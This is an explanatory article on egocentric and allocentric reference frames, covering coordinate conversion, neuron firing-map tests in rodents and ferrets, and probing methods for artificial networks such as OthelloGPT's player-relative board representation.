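# Egocentric and allocentric reference frames in the learned representations of networks and brains

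## Reference frames and what it means for a network to use one

Animals, robots and many artificial neural networks keep track of where things are. Any such record needs a reference frame, which is an origin to measure from and a set of axes to measure along. A network that tracks a wall might store it as "three metres to my left". This description is egocentric, meaning relative to the agent, and it goes out of date when the agent turns round. The network might instead store "the north wall", which is allocentric, meaning fixed to the world, and holds wherever the agent goes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have asked for decades which kind of description people and animals use. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial networks, now ask the same about programs that play board games or navigate simulated buildings.

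### Origins and axes

Klatzky (1998), in *Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Representations*, noted that researchers on human cognition and animal navigation often distinguished between egocentric and allocentric representations without defining the distinction well. Meilinger and Vosgerau (2010), in *Putting Egocentric and Allocentric into Perspective*, summarise the definitions Klatzky proposed. An egocentric coordinate system is centred on the navigator and oriented by the navigator's body, while an allocentric one is centred on an object or place other than the navigator. An egocentric system directly records each object's distance and direction from the navigator, but finding the distance between a lamp and a door requires a calculation. In an allocentric system, the lamp and the door keep their coordinates while the navigator walks about, but finding the navigator's distance from the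 lamp requires a calculation.

Spatial egocentric codes depend on the agent's heading, which is the direction the agent or its head points in the world frame. An agent's pose is its position and heading. An object's egocentric bearing is its direction relative to the heading. An animal has several egocentric frames because its eyes, head and trunk can point in different directions. The review *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* assigns each frame the orientation of its own body part. A simulated agent with one camera fixed to its body has only one egocentric frame.

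Under Klatzky's definition, an allocentric frame can be fixed to any object, and some engineers still use the word that way. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) describes a method for answering questions such as "Where is the bag relative to the man?" It puts the origin at the man, builds a rotation matrix from his right, down and front directions, and expresses the bag's position in those coordinates. This frame moves with the man, so it is clearer to call it object-centred and keep "allocentric" for coordinates fixed to the world. The difference hardly matters for an object that never moves, because its frame and the room's differ by a constant shift and rotation.

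Brain damage can affect the body's reference frame and an object's reference frame separately. According to *Visual Performance Fields*, patients with damage to the parietal cortex can lose awareness of the side of the body opposite the damage, or overlook one side of the objects in front of them.

A spatial description can also lack an origin. In Meilinger and Vosgerau's example, A lies 5 metres from B, B lies 5 metres from C, and the angle at B is 90 degrees. These constraints determine the triangle's shape but not its position or orientation.

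Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, questions whether brains have allocentric frames at all, suggesting that every spatial representation may depend on an egocentric one. According to the restatement of this argument in *Navigating space and the developing mind* (Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy, 2025), people reach an "allocentric" view by mentally moving their own body to another standpoint, so the result keeps the body's up-down and left-right axes. Even if world-fixed codes in brains derive from egocentric ones, their values could still stay the same when the animal turns, which is enough to meet the definition of allocentric.

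### Converting one frame into the other

Turning world coordinates into egocentric ones takes a subtraction and a rotation:

p_ego = R(−heading)(p_world − p_agent)

The subtraction moves the origin to the agent. The rotation matrix R(−heading) then turns the result backwards through the agent's heading, so that the first axis points wherever the agent points. Let x run east and y north, and measure the heading anticlockwise from east. If the landmark lies Δx east and Δy north of the agent, the formula becomes:

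ahead = cos(heading) · Δx + sin(heading) · Δy

left = −sin(heading) · Δx + cos(heading) · Δy

If an agent is at (2, 3) and a landmark is at (5, 7), the subtraction gives (3, 4). When the agent faces east, its heading is 0 and the rotation changes nothing, so the landmark is 3 ahead and 4 to the left. When the agent faces north, its heading is 90 degrees and the formula gives 4 ahead and −3 to the left, or 3 to the right. The distance is 5 in both cases, but the egocentric bearing changes from about 53 degrees left to about 37 degrees right, a total of 90 degrees, equal to the agent's turn.

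Subtracting the agent's position without rotating gives an intermediate frame, centred on the agent but with world-fixed axes, as in "3 east and 4 north of me". In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They only subtract in Atari games, where the player's figure has no meaningful orientation, and they point out that their Atari results therefore cover shifts of the scene but not rotations. In a game of tag whose figures have headings, they also rotate the coordinates. In simulated table football, they measure everything from the ball instead of the player.

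The table shows the same landmark through a turn and a step. The object-centred row uses a car parked at (5, 3), facing north.

| Frame | Agent at (2, 3), facing east | Agent at (2, 3), facing north | Agent at (2, 4), facing north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocentric | (5, 7) | (5, 7) | (5, 7) |
| Agent-centred, world-fixed axes | 3 east, 4 north | 3 east, 4 north | 3 east, 3 north |
| Egocentric | 3 ahead, 4 left | 4 ahead, 3 right | 3 ahead, 3 right |
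| Centred on the car | 4 ahead | 4 ahead | 4 ahead |

The formula p_world = p_agent + R(heading) p_ego converts an egocentric position back to an allocentric one, but it requires the agent's pose, which a purely egocentric list leaves out. Derstroff and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that it does little harm in most of their games because static objects can serve as landmarks. In the worked example, an agent that remembers the landmark's position (5, 7), knows it is facing north, and sees the landmark 4 ahead and 3 to the right can work out that it is at (2, 3). With two known landmarks, it could work out its heading too. According to Németh and colleagues, people convert egocentric views into allocentric form while building a mental map, and convert the map back when comparing it with what they see.

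### Relabelling in board games

Researchers who study game-playing networks usually mean something narrower by "egocentric". An Othello player has no position or heading on the board, but the label on each disc can depend on the player. A player-relative code labels discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a network trained on Othello moves represents the board this way. A black disc on D3 is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Its square is D3 on both turns, so the code's geometry is allocentric.

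The relabelling, like the spatial case, can be computed by multiplication. If black is +1 and white is −1, for both the disc and the player to move, the product of the two numbers is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Similarly, the rotation multiplies each displacement by a sine or cosine of the heading.

### Explicit and recoverable information

If a network encodes its own pose, a landmark's world coordinates are enough to determine its egocentric position, and vice versa. Finding the information for one frame inside a network therefore doesn't show which frame the network uses. That depends on which variable is explicit, meaning that a simple readout can extract it, and on whether later stages of the computation use that variable.

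Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability* that an internal state may carry information that isn't useful for the task, that useful information may be in an unusable format, and that a state that is both useful and usable may still have no effect in the system. Their example of a bad format is the retina. Its signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them much further before a simple readout could identify the object.

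An artificial network's internal state consists of activations, the numbers that its units take on for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum that each layer reads by a linear projection and adds its output to. A simple readout of a network is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that reads a variable from the activations by a weighted sum. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the answer, such as the true distance to a wall, and test it on new ones. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains the restriction to weighted sums in the case of brains. If a linear decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron with enough of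 the same inputs could perform the readout itself.

The conversion formula shows what a linear probe can and cannot distinguish. Suppose that weighted sums of a network's activations yield the landmark's world position, the agent's position, and the sine and cosine of the heading. A linear probe can then also recover the landmark's offset from the agent, such as "3 east and 4 north of me", even if the network never performs the subtraction, because a difference is a weighted sum. But the probe cannot rotate that offset to match the agent's heading, because rotation requires multiplying the offset by the sine and cosine. For example, the eastward offset must count +1 towards "ahead" when the agent faces east and −1 when it faces west, whereas a probe gives it one fixed weight. If a linear probe does find the egocentric position at every heading, then either the network has computed the rotation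 or its input was already egocentric. The same reasoning applies to Othello, where no weighted sum of disc colour and turn separates "mine" from "yours".

The format of a network's input can greatly affect performance. In an Atari game, absolute coordinates determine all the relative ones. Yet when Derstroff and colleagues gave a transformer agent relative coordinates instead of absolute ones, without changing its architecture, its pooled score over 13 games rose from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is roughly human level.

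Still, whether a code is simple to read depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues point out that single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, and they compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites strong evidence that artificial networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. A linear probe may therefore fail to find a variable that the network encodes in a nonlinear format.

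A more powerful decoder brings the opposite risk, that it will recover coordinates in a frame the experimenters chose and the network does not use. Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, examined an agent from 2017 that had learned to travel to the viewpoint shown in a target picture. Small nonlinear networks trained on its activations could decode its x and y coordinates. But the agent never builds a map with an origin and a coordinate frame, and its current goal and camera direction organised the activations more than its location did.

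A network may not use every variable that researchers can decode from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers intervene by editing its activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. If a network steers by the distance to a wall on its left, then reducing the stored distance should make the agent veer right. Interventions also have limits, as Hu and colleagues explain. An effect shows that a component matters but not what it computes, and when researchers disable one part of a transformer, later parts can partly compensate, which makes the disabled part's contribution harder to measure.

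### Single units, populations and behaviour

"The network's frame" can mean the frame of a single unit, of many units together, or of the agent's behaviour, and these can differ. Neuroscientists often start with a neuron's tuning, which is how its firing rate changes with a variable such as the direction of a wall. A neuron that fires when a wall is on the animal's left, whichever way the animal faces, has egocentric tuning regardless of how other neurons are tuned.

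A population of neurons can encode a variable even if no single neuron does. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables after leaving out the neurons that were individually selective for them. Suppose that each unit responds to one combination of a wall's egocentric bearing and the animal's heading. One weighted sum over the population then gives the wall's direction relative to the animal, and another gives its direction in the world. Both variables are explicit in the population, so we can't say which reference frame it uses until we know which sum the next stage takes. Individual coordinates are even less meaningful in a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.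 Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations.

Behaviour is weak evidence of whether an agent uses an egocentric or an allocentric frame. Movements are made relative to the body, and Meilinger and Vosgerau note that an allocentric memory must be converted into the navigator's current egocentric frame before it can guide action. An agent that can only turn left, turn right or go forward could make the same moves whether it consults a world-fixed map or matches what it sees to stored views.

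The wording of a task doesn't determine which reference frame people use to solve it. Amihai, Kozhevnikov and Kozhevnikov (2026), in *Distinct Neural Dynamics of Spatial Transformations*, asked 20 people to give the direction of a place in a pictured layout, either by imagining themselves in a character's position or by mentally rotating the layout. The two tasks used nearly identical pictures, and earlier work had shown that people often solve the supposedly egocentric perspective task by rotating the picture instead. The team therefore tested whether people were more accurate for targets in front of the imagined viewpoint than for targets behind it, which would be a sign of real perspective-taking. They found this difference only in the perspective task.

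Shortcuts can similarly be mistaken for evidence of a map. An animal that wanders out and then heads straight home may only be doing path integration, which means adding up its own movements as it goes. Németh and colleagues argue that this works in either frame. The animal could take the same straight path by tracking only the direction and distance home relative to its body, and updating them at every step and turn.

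## How to tell egocentric from allocentric coding

When an animal holds its head still and faces the front of a room, every sound has the same direction in both frames. A click 30 degrees to the right of the head is also 30 degrees to the right of the room's midline, so a neuron that responds to it could be using either frame. Town, Brimijoin and Bizley (2017), in *Egocentric and allocentric representations in auditory cortex*, separated the frames by recording from five ferrets that wandered around an arena looking for water while speakers played clicks. They plotted each neuron's response against the sound's angle from the head and against its angle in the room. For moments when a ferret sat at the centre facing forwards, the two curves were nearly the same, with an average squared correlation of 0.89. When the team used all the data, with heads pointing in many directions, the average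 fell to 0.52.

Every test of a reference frame has to separate egocentric from allocentric coordinates, so either the agent's pose must vary enough or the experimenter must move the environment.

### Egocentric firing maps

The standard picture of a spatial neuron is a floor plan coloured by firing rate. An egocentric firing map puts the animal at the centre, facing up the page, and shows where the walls were when the neuron fired. Hinman, Chapman and Hasselmo (2019), in *Neuronal representation of environmental boundaries in egocentric coordinates*, made such maps for the rat's dorsomedial striatum, a brain area involved in choosing actions. The procedure, with the bin sizes that Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Border cells without theta rhythmicity in the medial prefrontal cortex*, give, is as follows:

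1. For each video frame, take the animal's position and heading, and measure the distance to the wall in every direction, in steps of 3 degrees from the heading.
2. Sort these measurements into bins by angle and distance (2.5 cm per bin), and add up the time the animal spent with a wall in each bin.
3. Count the neuron's spikes in the same bins.
4. Divide the spikes by the time.

A neuron that fires when a wall is close on the left produces a single bright patch on the left of the map. To measure how one-sided a map is, researchers treat each bin as an arrow that points at the bin's angle θ and is as long as the firing rate F in that bin. They then average the arrows over all n angles and m distances:

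mean resultant = (1 / nm) · Σ F(θ, distance) · e^(iθ)

The length of this average arrow is the mean resultant length. In *Egocentric boundary vector tuning of the retrosplenial cortex*, Alexander, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) set three conditions for calling a neuron an egocentric boundary cell. The mean resultant length had to exceed 99% of the values from shuffled data, the preferred angle had to move by less than 45 degrees between the two halves of a session, and the preferred distance had to change by less than 50%. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region that connects sensory and motor areas with the hippocampus, 96 of 555 neurons met all three. When the team measured angles from the rat's direction of movement instead of its head direction, 119 did, so the count depends partly on the choice of axis.

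The shuffle slides the whole spike train along the recording by a random interval, which breaks the link between the neuron's firing and everything the animal did. Passing the test rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the wall's bearing drives the neuron. A neuron tuned to any variable that correlates with having a wall on the left would also pass. The average arrow can also miss real tuning, because two equal patches of firing on opposite sides of the animal cancel out.

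### Uneven headings near walls

A mouse beside a wall mostly runs along it, so it samples some headings far more than others. *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* (Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki, 2017) showed how this distorts the firing maps of head direction cells, neurons that fire when the head points in one world-fixed direction. Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second when the mouse faces south and is otherwise silent. Beside the east wall, the mouse runs south half the time and north half the time, so the cell averages 5 spikes a second. Beside the north wall, the mouse runs east or west, so the cell averages 0. In the middle of the floor, where the mouse faces all four ways equally often, the cell averages 2.5. A map of its firing rate by position therefore shows strong firing along the east and west walls, although position has no effect on the cell.

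Peyrache and colleagues correct for this by generating artificial spike trains that depend only on the animal's heading and the cell's heading preference. They measure how much information about position these trains appear to carry and subtract it from the real cell's value. For typical head direction cells in the thalamus, almost no position information remained.

A harder case is a cell tuned to place and heading together. Imagine a room whose only wall runs along the east side, and two cells. One fires when the rat is near the east wall and heading south, which is an allocentric description. The other fires when a wall is close on the rat's left, whichever way the rat faces. With angles measured anticlockwise from east, the wall lies in direction 0, and its egocentric bearing is:

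bearing = direction of the wall − heading = −heading

The wall is on the left (bearing 90 degrees) exactly when the rat heads south (heading −90 degrees), and the rat's distance to the wall is equivalent to its east–west position. Because the two descriptions are always true at the same moments in this room, more data cannot distinguish the two cells, even if the rat samples every heading equally.

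Testing other walls distinguishes egocentric from allocentric coding. The west wall lies in direction 180 degrees, so it is on the left when the rat heads north. The table also includes a pure head direction cell for comparison.

| Situation | Fires when heading south | Fires near the east wall when heading south | Fires with a wall close on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| East wall, heading south | yes | yes | yes |
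| East wall, heading north | no | no | no |
| Open floor, heading south | yes | no | no |
| West wall, heading south | yes | no | no |
| West wall, heading north | no | no | yes |
| North wall, heading east | no | no | yes |
| South wall, heading west | no | no | yes |

Activity on the open floor identifies the head direction cell, and activity at the other three walls distinguishes the remaining two cells. For a cell tuned to objects, a single post in the middle of an open floor would also work as a test, because the rat can pass it on the left while heading in any direction.

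Four walls help only if the analysis checks each one separately, and the egocentric firing map pools them. If the rat spends equal time at each wall, the place-and-heading cell fires at 10 spikes a second for a quarter of the time that a wall is on the left, and never when a wall is on the right. Its map shows 2.5 spikes a second on the left and 0 on the right. This map is weaker than a true egocentric cell's but just as one-sided, and it could pass the shuffle test.

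Peyrache and colleagues found a real cell of this type in the postsubiculum, a cortical area that receives the thalamic heading signal. It fired when the mouse headed south along the east wall, but not along the west wall. They compared runs with a wall on the left and on the right, and found that heading combined with a wall on the left predicted the cell's firing better than heading combined with particular walls. There was little evidence to separate the two accounts, because a mouse heading due south with a wall close on its left must be beside the east wall, and so only spikes at other headings can favour one over the other.

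Egocentric cells can also be mistaken for allocentric ones. Alexander and colleagues found that many egocentric boundary cells had four preferred headings in a square arena, aligned with the walls. A researcher who looked only at heading would have taken them for unusual compass cells. When the team recorded 23 egocentric boundary cells in both square and circular arenas, the egocentric maps stayed the same, but the population's heading tuning lost its four peaks in the circle.

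A quicker test compares a cell's firing when the animal runs clockwise and anticlockwise round the walls. Seen from above, a rat running clockwise has the wall on its left, and one running anticlockwise has it on its right. Long and colleagues used this test on 110 border cells, neurons that fire near the edges of an arena, in the rat's prefrontal cortex. They labelled a cell egocentric if it fired more than twice as much in one direction as in the other, which gave 20 left cells and 39 right cells, and they called the other 51 allocentric. When they put an extra wall into the arena, left and right cells preferred opposite headings along the same side of it, as expected if they are egocentric.

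The label "allocentric" is less certain here. The rats rarely faced the walls head-on, and a cell tuned to a wall straight ahead would fire equally in both running directions and so count as allocentric. Also, 100 of the 110 cells fired along all four walls. A cell that fires near any wall at any heading encodes only distance, which is the same in both frames.

### Comparing statistical models

Researchers can test which of two models, one for each frame, better predicts the spikes, instead of inspecting maps. They usually score the models with the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

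Alexander and colleagues fitted a model with three groups of predictors: allocentric (heading and x and y position), self-motion (speed and turning) and egocentric (distance and bearing to the centre of the arena). They then removed each group in turn and measured how much worse the model fit. For egocentric boundary cells, removing the egocentric group worsened the fit more than removing the allocentric group, by a median of 187 points on the criterion. For the other neurons, the difference was about −15. The self-motion predictors mattered far less than the egocentric ones, which argues against movement as the explanation for the egocentric coding. A rat with a wall on its left is more likely to turn right, so a cell that responds to right turns could look egocentric.

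The same analysis shows why a single label can mislead. For every egocentric boundary cell, removing at least one other group also made the model significantly worse, so these cells carry some allocentric or self-motion information too.

Town and colleagues fitted two models to each unit, one using the sound's angle from the head and the other its angle in the room. The head model fitted better for 72 of 91 units and the room model for 19. The ferrets tended to face the front of the arena, so the two angles were correlated, with a squared correlation of about 0.25. To see how much this could distort the results, the team had first run simulated head-centred and world-centred neurons through the ferrets' real movements. Each kind showed some spurious tuning in the wrong frame, and more of it in sessions with a narrower range of headings. When the team required a real unit's tuning to exceed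 the predicted spurious tuning, and corrected for testing 92 units, 69 were head-centred, 6 were world-centred and 17 were neither. Most units were head-centred under both tests, but the number of world-centred units depended heavily on the test.

A model comparison ranks only the models the researchers thought of. If the allocentric model is crude, an egocentric one may fit an allocentric cell better. In the room with one wall, two equally flexible models would fit the data equally well, since they make the same predictions.

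The approach also works for signals that pool many neurons. *Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* reports a study of people that used three models to predict which of 32 conditions should produce similar brain activity. Under the egocentric model, two conditions are similar if the target object is on the same side of the person. Under the first allocentric model, they are similar if the target lies in the same direction in the same room, and the second extends this to other rooms with the same layout. Activity in the parietal and retrosplenial cortex matched the egocentric model but neither allocentric one. However, a pooled signal can hide a minority of neurons that use a different reference frame. When Town and colleagues averaged all their ferret units, the average followed the head and showed no visible sign of the world-centred units.

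### The receptive-field shift index

A neuron's receptive field is the region of space where a stimulus makes it respond. If the eyes move and the field moves with them, the neuron is eye-centred. If the field stays put, it isn't. The shift index turns this into a number:

index = shift of the receptive field / shift of the eyes

In *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured how far neurons' receptive fields move when the eyes move. Three monkeys with fixed heads looked at one point on a screen and then at another, usually 15 degrees away, while small squares flashed at positions on a grid. Each neuron's index is the shift of its field divided by the shift of the eyes, so a field that moves 12 degrees when the eyes move 15 has an index of 0.8. A purely eye-centred neuron has an index of 1, and a purely head-centred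 one has an index of 0. The study covered 522 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area and the frontal eye fields, two areas that link vision with eye movements. Most had an index between 0 and 1, much closer to 1, and only a small fraction were fully head-centred.

Earlier studies of these areas used a fixed row of targets, which could not show where each field was centred. Yang and colleagues fitted the grid to each neuron and mapped its field in two dimensions. They also compared the shapes of the two maps after aligning them in each frame.

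A score of 0 on the index could mean either a head frame or a room frame, because the monkeys' heads were fixed to their chairs and the two frames never moved relative to each other. To tell an egocentric frame from an allocentric one, the experimenter has to turn the head or body while the stimuli stay still. The index also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds, only where. Eye position can scale a neuron's response without moving its field, which is called a gain field. Such a neuron scores 1, meaning eye-centred, but a linear readout can recover head-centred location from a population of them.

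### Rotating, reshaping and duplicating the environment

Moving the arena walls or a landmark relative to the wider room can show which of the three a cell follows. In a fixed arena, they always keep the same relation to each other, so no amount of free exploration can separate them.

Hinman and colleagues rotated a square arena by 45 degrees inside the testing room. The 19 egocentric boundary cells they recorded kept their preferred distance and bearing to the walls. Three head direction cells in the same recordings stayed aligned with the room, which counts against the possibility that the boundary cells kept their relation to the walls because they read from an allocentric map that had rotated with the arena. Alexander and colleagues repeated the test on 29 egocentric boundary cells and four head direction cells and got the same result.

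Changing the arena's size can also show whether a cell codes distance to the walls or to the centre, since each distance determines the other in an arena of fixed size. Alexander and colleagues enlarged their arena from 1.25 to as much as 1.75 metres across, and 13 cells kept firing at the same distance from the wall. This rules out the centre as the anchor, even though their statistical models had used it as a convenient stand-in for the walls.

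Changing the shape of an enclosure can show how much of the surroundings a cell responds to. LaChance and Hasselmo (2024), in *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices*, inserted walls that turned a square into an L. In the square, a model based on nearby walls and one based on the centre of the whole space predict much the same firing. In the L, the firing of retrosplenial cells shifted towards the nearby-walls model, and that of postrhinal cells shifted towards the whole-space model. Both groups are egocentric, so this test shows which features of the surroundings a cell encodes, but not whether the coding is egocentric or allocentric.

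Duplicating a landmark can show whether a cell that seems to encode head direction is responding to the landmark's bearing instead. LaChance and Hasselmo trained rats in a square with one white card on the south wall, so facing south was nearly the same as facing the card. They then put an identical card on the north wall. Head direction cells in the postrhinal cortex, and some in the retrosplenial cortex, began to fire in two opposite directions, which suggests that the card's bearing had partly driven them. Head direction cells in and beside the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with spatial signals, still fired in only one direction.

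*The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers* reports that place cells, which fire when an animal is in one part of its environment, repeat their firing in identical compartments arranged in parallel, but not when the same compartments fan out in different directions. A cell driven only by the view on entering a compartment should repeat its firing in both layouts, so these cells must also receive information about a world-fixed direction. Damage to part of the head direction system increases repetition in the fanned-out compartments, which suggests that this system supplies the information.

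### Multidirectional cells in the retrosplenial cortex

Some neurons in the rat's retrosplenial cortex have several preferred headings, in a pattern that matches the symmetry of the apparatus. In Zhang, Grieves and Jeffery (2022), *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex*, 18 rats explored two kinds of multi-room box. In a box with two rectangular compartments, the second a half-turn copy of the first, 48 of 575 cells had two opposite preferred headings. In a box with four square compartments, each turned 90 degrees from the last, 67 of 743 cells had four preferred headings at right angles. Ordinary head direction cells numbered 27 in the two-compartment box and 75 in the four-compartment box.

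Egocentric boundary coding was an obvious candidate to explain the peaks in the cells' directional tuning. Alexander and colleagues had proposed that it could explain two-directional cells reported earlier, and their own cells had shown four-way heading tuning in a square arena. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if walls produced the peaks, the preferred headings should cluster in particular directions across the population. Instead, the headings were spread evenly around the circle, as was the time the rats spent facing each direction. The team also built egocentric firing maps for the directional cells, and only four cells met the published criteria.

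The cells' behaviour in a round arena also counts against the egocentric account. An egocentric boundary cell should lose its heading preference there, as the ones Alexander and colleagues recorded did. Zhang and colleagues recorded 73 multidirectional cells in a cylinder with one cue card. Of these, 45 had no preferred heading, but 28 had a single preferred heading, which is hard to explain by walls alone.

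The rejection leaves some questions open. In single trials, multidirectional cells passed the egocentric criteria significantly more often than head direction cells did, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be a statistical artefact of firing in several directions. They also built their maps from movement direction, although Alexander and colleagues had found stronger egocentric tuning with head direction. Citing Alexander and colleagues, they write that tuning to several directions had never appeared in a single compartment before rats had experienced a symmetrical one. But that study reported four-pronged tuning in a single square arena, which weakens the argument.

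These objections don't affect the even spread of preferred headings, which makes walls an unlikely cause. Other egocentric explanations remain possible because the maps covered the walls but not the doorway or the cue card. Nine of the 67 four-way cells had only one preferred heading within each compartment, and it turned by 90 degrees from one compartment to the next, as the doorway and card did. Seeing the card can't be essential, because 21 of 28 four-way cells kept their pattern in a first trial in darkness with the cards removed.

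### Probes at different headings

Researchers who study artificial networks can record every unit, choose every input and edit any activation, but they still face the same basic problem. A linear probe for egocentric position may score highly because the network encodes egocentric position, or because the two frames cannot be distinguished in the test data.

The size of the second effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let a network encode only a landmark's offset east and north of the agent, and let the offsets be equally spread in all directions and unrelated to the agent's heading. The best linear probe for "how far ahead" then explains this share of the variance:

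R² = (average cosine of heading)² + (average sine of heading)²

This R² is the square of the mean resultant length of the agent's headings. It is 0 if the headings are uniform around the circle, 0.41 if they are uniform within 90 degrees of north on either side, and 0.91 if they are uniform within 30 degrees. An agent that mostly walks north could therefore get an excellent egocentric score without having any egocentric code.

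Even with uniform headings, a high score for one frame doesn't rule out the other, because the same activations may encode both explicitly. Researchers should therefore fit probes to both targets, using the same type of probe, number of outputs, training data and penalty on large weights. The outputs are easy to match for position, which takes two numbers in either frame ("ahead and left" or "east and north"), and for a board square, which takes three classes ("mine, yours or empty" or "black, white or empty"). A probe for an angle should predict its sine and cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. Running the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network shows how much training has added to the score.

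Training a probe at one heading and testing it at another is more revealing than comparing scores. For example, a researcher could train a probe to decode how far ahead a landmark is, using only moments when the agent faces north. In that training data, the distance ahead and the distance north are the same. If the landmark is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the agent, and the agent then turns to face east, the correct answer changes from 4 to 3. The probe will output 3 if the network's code is egocentric, but still output 4 if the code has world-fixed axes.

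In a board game, the player to move plays the role that heading plays in navigation. A researcher can train a probe to tell black discs from white on Black's turns, then test it on White's. If the network codes colour, the probe will keep working. If it codes "mine" and "yours", as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in Othello, the probe should swap the colours on almost every occupied square, so its accuracy there would fall close to zero, far below chance.

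The pattern of errors matters more than the drop in accuracy. A probe may transfer badly because turning changes the activations in some unrelated way, and its outputs would then be wrong without matching the other frame. The benchmark for transfer is the score of a probe trained at the new heading. If the network holds both codes, training at one heading cannot distinguish them, and the probe may put some weight on each. It might then output an intermediate value such as 3.5, like a receptive field that shifts halfway.

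### Removing and editing directions

To find out whether two codes are separate, a researcher can delete one and look for the other. A linear probe reads the activations a along a direction w, and when w has length 1 this formula removes everything the probe could read:

a_new = a − (w · a) w

After deleting each of the egocentric probe's directions from the network's activations, the researcher trains new probes for both frames on what is left. If the allocentric probe still scores well, its information did not depend on the deleted directions. If both probes fail, the two codes overlapped, or the data never separated them. Sometimes the new egocentric probe also succeeds, which means the network held a second copy. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much any deletion lowers the probes' scores. The test locates linearly readable information, but a nonlinear copy can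 remain after the deletion, and the test doesn't show that the network uses the information.

To identify the reference frame with interventions, researchers have to make them at several headings. Suppose that an edit makes a north-facing agent veer right. The edit might mean "the wall on the left is closer" or "the west wall is closer". When the agent faces south, the west wall is on its right, so an egocentric edit should still make it veer right, while an allocentric one should make it veer left. When it faces east, the west wall is behind it, so an allocentric edit should not make it veer, but an egocentric one should still make it veer right.

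A consistent result at every heading shows that the edited direction affects behaviour in that frame, but the network may still have computed the egocentric variable from an allocentric one at an earlier stage. Editing the earlier variable and checking whether the later one changes can test this. Van Wijngaarden, Babl and Ito (2020) did a similar test in rats in *Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding*. Inhibiting the medial entorhinal cortex, which contains allocentric cells, disrupted the egocentric coding of walls in the retrosplenial cortex. Inhibiting the retrosplenial cortex did not disrupt border coding in the entorhinal cortex.

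## Othello networks code the board relative to the player to move

Researchers have applied most of the artificial-network methods described above to one Othello network. The first team to examine it probed for each disc's colour rather than for whether the disc belonged to the player to move, and concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

### The game and the network

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares of an 8-by-8 board, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then turns those opposing discs over to change their colour. A player with no such move passes. A disc may change colour many times during a game, but a filled square never becomes empty again.

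In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary had one word for each of the 60 squares that start empty. The training data contained no boards, colours or rules, and the main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory alone can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team retrained the network without any games that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games.

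The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. They were wrong on more than 25% when applied to an untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained network didn't come simply from computing the board from the list of moves.

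### From colour to ownership

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a single neuron whose responses suggested another explanation. On Black's turns, the neuron responded when D1 held a white disc and E2 held a black one. On White's turns, it responded when the colours were swapped. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player to move.

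Nanda therefore trained one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Each was nearly perfect on the turns of the player it was trained on. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns, though less well in the corners, once Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" outputs. If the network coded the board by colour, the probes would have transferred without this swap. The two probes had also learned almost exactly opposite directions.

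Nanda and colleagues followed this up with a single linear probe that labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" on every turn. The table shows the share of squares that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Labels | Lowest layer score | Highest layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, untrained network | not stated | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Most common label for that square and move number | colour | 61.8% | 61.8% |
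| Linear probe | colour | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | colour | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |

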